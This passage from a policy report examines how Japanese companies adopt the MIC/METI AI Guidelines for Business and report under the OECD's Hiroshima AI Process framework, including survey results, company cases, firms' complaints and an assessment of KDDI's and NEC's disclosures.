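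Ten of the firms had AI systems whose output reached people outside the company without a human check. One firm said it assessed risks before launch but was still considering regular checks afterwards. Companies that only use AI averaged 2.2, and Sakuma suspected that they were leaving safety to their vendors. He concluded that many companies had set up the formal organisation but still had work to do on technical measures and transparency. These firms chose to join a governance association and graded themselves, so the average Japanese company is unlikely to be doing better.

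The company cases in the appendix are more detailed, but they too describe how companies organise themselves. For version 1.2, MIC and METI updated the cases of NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT DATA to cover how the companies analyse risks and have strengthened their organisation and rules as AI has spread. The ministries also added cases on IBM, which has a Responsible Technology Board, and Amazon Web Services, which is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

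SoftBank gave the fullest account of how the Guidelines fit into this kind of structure. Urano (浦野), a member of MIC's expert group, told the February 2026 meeting that the company uses them in its governance rules, its criteria for checking AI projects' risks, and its internal audits. SoftBank also uses them as a basis for decisions in risk review meetings, to train managers and staff, and as a common language with customers. If the system works as described, it goes well beyond a policy document, because projects have to go through the checks. But the minutes include no example of a project that SoftBank stopped, delayed or redesigned as a result.

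Fujitsu turned the ten common principles into a set of *karuta*, a traditional Japanese card game, to teach AI ethics. It has used the cards to train employees, including AI researchers, and held a workshop with pupils at a secondary school in November 2025. Fujitsu reports that the game improved understanding even among the researchers, but the reported improvement does not show whether anyone then built a system differently.

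It is also hard to tell whether the Guidelines caused companies' practices, because some companies had AI rules before 2024. One respondent to the first survey had based its published AI principles on MIC's older guidelines and was already assessing risks at the planning stage under them. The new Guidelines may have changed how such a company organized its policy more than what it did. Stronger evidence would be a test that a company added or a launch that it postponed because of the Guidelines, but neither the surveys nor SoftBank's presentation included such an example.

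### What firms complain about, and how the ministries responded

**Length and layout.** One company told MIC that it had tried to read the Guidelines and given up. Business users complained about pages meant for developers and asked for separate volumes. Others disliked the PDF format, where a search can miss a keyword split across two lines.

In March 2026 the ministries published a draft user's handbook, *AI事業者ガイドライン活用の手引き（案）* (2026), for organisations starting from scratch. The 39-slide handbook recommends four preparations: find out where the organisation uses AI, set up a way to assess risks, set up a way to report incidents, and write rules suited to the AI in use. It then points readers to the relevant pages of the Guidelines.

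MIC also planned a chatbot for the end of March that would let users pick their role and topic or type a question. Oh-Ebashi noted that it was still under consideration in July. The handbook should help beginners, but the ministries have not split up the Guidelines themselves.

Several firms found the Guidelines too abstract to tell whether a particular product met them. One used them only to check for omissions and turned to AI companies' papers for actual tests. The checklist had the same weakness, since firms had to say whether they were "doing" something with no standard for how much was enough. One respondent defended it as a model for companies' own checklists, and that role may partly explain why only 9% had used it or the worksheet.

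In December 2025, MIC's secretariat proposed adding two ways to estimate risk. The first multiplies the severity of one incident by the number of people or the area it would affect, which relies on judgement but doesn't require a probability. The second multiplies the loss from one incident by its probability. If a faulty claims summary would cost an insurer 1 million yen and the chance of one in a year were 2%, the expected annual loss would be 20,000 yen. The insurer could compare that figure with the cost of prevention, but many firms lack the data to calculate it.

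The secretariat also proposed naming uses that deserve special care, and showed the EU's eight high-risk areas as a reference. According to the March slides, the ministries instead explained the risk-based approach more fully and added references to the EU list and a report by the AI Governance Association. The handbook adds a simple example in which a risk assessment group must approve high-risk uses and the department itself only has to check other uses, but firms still have to decide which uses are high-risk.

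**Unclear roles.** IT contractors said that they counted as providers under the Guidelines but often worked more like business users. In version 1.2, the ministries moved fine-tuning into the developer's role and added examples. In one, a company that uses a code-writing AI to build an AI system for a customer is both a business user and a provider. Sakuma welcomed the clearer roles but wanted a flowchart. AI agents may soon make the roles unclear again, and Fujimoto said that MIC might have to consider a fourth role, an "AI operator".

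In the 2024 survey and interviews, companies doubted that a small firm or start-up could work out what to do from the text, and asked for a minimum standard. The handbook tells firms to adapt the Guidelines to their size and to use existing structures where they can, but it sets no minimum. Sudo (須藤), who chairs the parent conference of MIC's expert group, said that local governments, by contrast, read the Guidelines closely and ask for more detail, partly because officials have to explain their plans to local assemblies.

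Some staff mistakenly believed that they had to satisfy every point in the Guidelines. The handbook now states near the beginning that the Guidelines impose no duty and that businesses should not apply everything unchanged. This is accurate and should save small firms wasted effort. A reluctant supplier can also show this official statement to a customer who asks for compliance.

**Cost and competition.** In 2024, a company that mainly acts as a provider said it took considerable effort to persuade developers and users to do their part. It also feared that following the Guidelines could put it at a disadvantage, because many rivals probably ignored them. Another company said that applying them to trial projects raised costs so much that neither it nor its customers gained.

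MIC's secretariat accepted in December 2025 that nothing encouraged firms to use the Guidelines, and suggested an award for good practice. The ministries' March 2026 slides do not mention an award, and list only the handbook and the chatbot as tools to support use. Those tools help a little by making compliance cheaper, but they don't protect a firm from a competitor that skips the tests and charges less.

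## How do the Guidelines lead to HAIP reporting, and which Japanese firms report?

A company benefits more from careful testing if customers can see that it was done. The checklist in the Guidelines does little to show them because it is for internal use. HAIP reporting is meant for outsiders: companies answer questions about how they follow the Code, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. Nine Japanese companies reported in the first round, more than from any other country. By 30 November 2026, eight had reported in the second round, behind France's ten.

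### The sentence in Part 3

The Guidelines connect to HAIP reporting near the end of Part 3, where MIC and METI write in version 1.2 that advanced developers who comply with the Code "are expected to participate in the 'reporting framework.'"

Version 1.0 had no such sentence because it came out ten months before the scheme opened on 7 February 2025. The ministries added the sentence in version 1.1, on 28 March 2025, and Anderson Mori & Tomotsune list it among that version's changes. In version 1.2, the ministries kept it and added a short list of benefits that participants had reported.

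The sentence came too late to explain why most of the Japanese companies joined. In its *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), published seven weeks before version 1.1, MIC named seven that intended to report: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. All seven had reported by 23 April. NTT says in the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2025) that its involvement began even earlier, with an international task force that worked on the scheme after the Hiroshima summit.

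A company that follows the Guidelines reports only if it separately decides to answer the OECD's questions under its own name. In MIC's 2025 survey, about 55 respondents had used the Guidelines in managing AI, while only nine Japanese companies reported that year. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the ministries expect reports only from advanced developers. Parts 4 and 5 of the Guidelines, for AI providers and AI business users, do not mention reporting.

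### From questionnaire to publication

Any organisation based in Japan can report, because Japan belongs to the OECD. Organisations in 13 other countries, including Indonesia and Thailand, cannot report, although their governments support the Hiroshima process.

Suppose the insurance-software firm from the earlier examples wants to take part. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* and the current form, it would go through these steps:

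1. It chooses its role. The OECD's labels are model developer, application developer and deployer, which roughly match the three roles in the Guidelines. The firm is an application developer, and arguably also a model developer because it trains the model further.
2. It answers questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, public information about its systems, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.
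3. It attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD's staff check that the firm is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
5. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the firm's name and lists the firm under the "HAIP Brand".
6. The firm reports again within twelve months.

In the disclaimer above its list of reports, the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. It adds that the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

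Under the pilot rules, the OECD may remove a company from the brand page if its information was inaccurate, its actions did not match its report, or it has not reported for over a year. But without checks of its own, the OECD would probably need a customer, journalist or employee to point out a false answer.

### What changed in May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the scheme on 28 May 2026. The first version had 39 questions, which companies mostly answered in free text. Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but combines tick-boxes with free text, shows which roles each question applies to, and covers AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), the revisions extend the scheme beyond large model developers to other developers and deployers.

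Deployers were already reporting before the update. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that six of 24 first-round reports took mainly a deployer's perspective. The update gave such companies a form that suits them better, with fewer questions about the training of models they had not built.

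Some of the new questions are also more precise. The first version asked how an organisation tests its systems and gave red-teaming as an example. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has separate boxes for internal and independent third-party red-teaming, and companies must say whether a national AI safety institute was involved. They must also describe who can approve a release and what evidence that person needs.

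In another question, the OECD asks how the company decides that a severe risk is "unreasonable", a term the G7 left undefined in the Code. A company without formal thresholds may describe its general decision process instead, so the OECD, like the G7, has left the definition to companies.

The Guidelines are now out of date on HAIP reporting. Version 1.2 is two months older than the new form, and in it the ministries still expect only advanced developers to report. The insurers that use the claims-drafting service could report as deployers, but they would not learn this from Part 5. MIC has since published a separate guide for newcomers, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), which explains the purpose of each question and gives common answers and good practice from the first round. This should save new participants time, though a company could also copy the usual answers from it.

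### Which Japanese companies have reported

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list had 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. The table compares the Japanese reports with the pledges that the OECD (2026) published when it launched version 2.0.

| Company | First-round report | Named among the May 2026 pledges | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | 11 April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | 11 April 2025 | Yes | None listed |
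| NEC | 15 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | Yes | None listed |
| KDDI | 18 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Fujitsu | 22 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Rakuten | 23 April 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Hitachi | 13 November 2025 | No | Yes |
| ABEJA | 18 November 2025 | Yes | None listed |
| Ubie | None | No | Yes |
| Cognisant | None | No | Yes |

Six of the nine Japanese companies from the first round reported again in 2026, close to the overall rate of about 16 out of 25 organisations. Japan's share of reports still fell from 36% to 23% because most of the newcomers came from elsewhere. According to a University of Tokyo (2026) report on a November 2025 event, Japan had more participating companies than any other country. France, which had none in the first round, had overtaken it a year later.

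The pledges did not reliably predict which companies would report. Three of the seven Japanese companies listed among the pledges have no 2026 report, while NTT, Hitachi, Ubie and Cognisant reported without being listed.

The OECD gives no reasons for the three gaps. It accepts reports at any time, so the companies may just be late. At the end of November, ABEJA's last report was just over a year old. SoftBank and Preferred Networks had last reported in April 2025, so they were more than seven months past the twelve-month interval in the pilot rules. The OECD still displayed their old reports, and on its launch page it only "invited" organisations to update annually.

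SoftBank described its use of the Guidelines to MIC's expert group in February 2026 and then pledged to report under version 2.0. Six months later, it had no new report on the list. SoftBank may use the Guidelines internally as thoroughly as it described, but outsiders have no up-to-date report under the Code to compare with its account.

Some Japanese developers of large language models have never reported. CyberAgent and Stockmark, for example, have both released models they trained from scratch, but neither is on the list for either round. The definition of advanced AI is so loose that it is hard to say whether the ministries expect them to take part. Another developer, ELYZA, has no report of its own but appears in the report of its parent company, KDDI.

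### What KDDI and NEC disclosed

In their 2025 reports, KDDI and NEC describe their procedures at some length, but neither company gives any results in its answers on testing.

When asked how it tests systems before they leave development, KDDI answered in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that project teams complete a risk checklist at the planning stage, and internal auditors interview them about it. KDDI also consults outside experts when needed. This process reviews plans more than it tests models. KDDI says elsewhere that it runs tests in an isolated environment before launch, but it doesn't say what it tests for.

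KDDI explains how ELYZA filters offensive material out of its training data and respects websites' instructions not to collect their content, but KDDI's answers on testing do not cover how ELYZA checks a finished model.

NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more specific. It mentions red-teaming, a dataset for detecting bias before shipment, and quarterly scans of servers exposed to the internet. But under "independent external testing" NEC includes penetration tests (simulated break-ins) by its own staff or by specialists at group companies, provided they are separate from the project, and few customers would call that external. NEC also says that outside parties assess the security of its generative AI, so some of its testing seems to be independent. The separate boxes in version 2.0 should make the two kinds of testing easier to tell apart.

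In their answers on classifying and testing for risks, neither company mentions weapons or self-replicating models, two of the Code's seven risks. They may have good reason to think their systems pose neither risk, but they do not say so.

KDDI accepts incident reports through its general contact form and shares information with public bodies and industry associations. NEC explains problems to the customers affected and says incident information is "Not publicly shared". The Code encourages companies to reward people who report weaknesses but does not require it, and neither company does so.

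**Governance.** KDDI relies on group-wide AI principles, the checklist and staff training. NEC involves its chief risk officer and publishes its principles on AI and human rights, but keeps its detailed rules confidential. It gives one example of a change, an update to its image generation policy, which it made because the risk of copyright infringement seemed higher for images than for text.

The other Japanese reports are similar. NTT (2025) uses a common checklist across the group and sorts AI uses into unacceptable, high and limited risk. Rakuten has a specialised department for AI safety and security. Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes ethical principles for planning, introducing and maintaining AI.

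KDDI cites the Guidelines twice in its report on the Code. It takes them into account when classifying risks, along with the EU's AI Act and a framework from the US standards agency NIST. When asked whether it uses international standards for AI governance, it names the Guidelines and explains that they are based on such standards. The reasoning is slightly circular, because the ministries drew on the Code when writing the Guidelines, but it is direct evidence that a company connected the Guidelines with the Code.

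KDDI also mistakenly attributes the Guidelines to MIC and MEXT, the education ministry, instead of MIC and METI. NEC's answers to the same two questions do not mention the Guidelines, although the Guidelines could still have influenced its practices.

### Why companies report

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 first-round participants, most of them Japanese companies and four from the United States, and then held a consultation meeting. According to Bogen and colleagues' summary, the companies' motives varied widely. Some interviewees worried about the trade-off between flexibility and standardisation. The researchers' idea of ranking or scoring reports also drew objections.

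NTT says in the handbook that its work on the Hiroshima process led to more discussions with officials, legislators and academics, and to press coverage. It believes it became widely known as a leader in managing AI risk. It also says the work made it easier to get the group's companies to support common measures.

The benefits listed in version 1.2 of the Guidelines are mostly internal too. Participants reported better coordination between teams, a way to compare their governance with international standards, clearer internal communication, and a better view of where money and staff for risk management were going. These gains are plausible because a company needs information from many departments to fill in the form. But the claims come from organisations that chose to take part, including NTT, which helped to shape the scheme.

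Bogen and colleagues compared the 24 reports available in late November 2025. To reach a wider group, they also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had worked on the scheme. About half of the respondents had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so awareness among AI companies generally could be lower.

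The study also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force behind the scheme had submitted a report. The others cannot have been unaware of the scheme. More likely, many of them saw too little to gain from reporting.

### Flexibility against verification

The first-round reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Many companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The questionnaire contributed to these problems because many questions were only about whether an organisation did something.

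The length of a HAIP report is not a reliable sign of its quality. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists 18 pages for NEC, 13 for Preferred Networks, 60 for Microsoft and 10 for Anthropic. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, so some of the substance was on other web pages that could later change.

Telecoms and IT services firms, the largest group among the Japanese participants, tended to fit AI into their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. Bogen and colleagues found that these firms engaged little with the risks specific to the most advanced models. KDDI's and NEC's answers are consistent with this finding. A bank choosing between the two companies could learn from their answers that both use checklists, but not which company's systems fail less often.

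Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported in the first round, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's researchers later joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties do not seem to have softened the study's criticism.

Supporters of the scheme think its flexibility is why companies join at all. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) presents it as a strength that HAIP is non-binding and open to organisations across countries and industries. Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, argued similarly in May 2026 that wider participation would help AI spread to firms of all sizes. Strict checks would cost money, and small companies would probably be the first to drop out. Of the first 24 participants, 18 already had at least 250 employees.

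The 2026 figures partly support this view. Organisations filed more reports than in the first round, and about 19 of the 35 came from first-time participants. But more than half of these newcomers were French, in a year when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Promotion by the French government may have mattered as much as the simpler form. In Japan, where companies already knew the scheme, the simpler form brought in two new participants, but three earlier ones have not yet reported again.

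Bogen and colleagues point out that firms with weak practices may also resist making reports easier to compare, because comparison would expose them. When reports are hard to compare, firms with strong practices gain less from reporting because readers cannot easily tell them apart from the rest.

A report can be verified in part. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts an outsider has audited, who did the audit, when, and what they found. A small company with no audit could say so and still take part, and buyers would know which claims had some independent support. Version 2.0's box for third-party red-teaming is a small step in this direction, but buyers can't tell from a tick who ran the test or whether the system passed.
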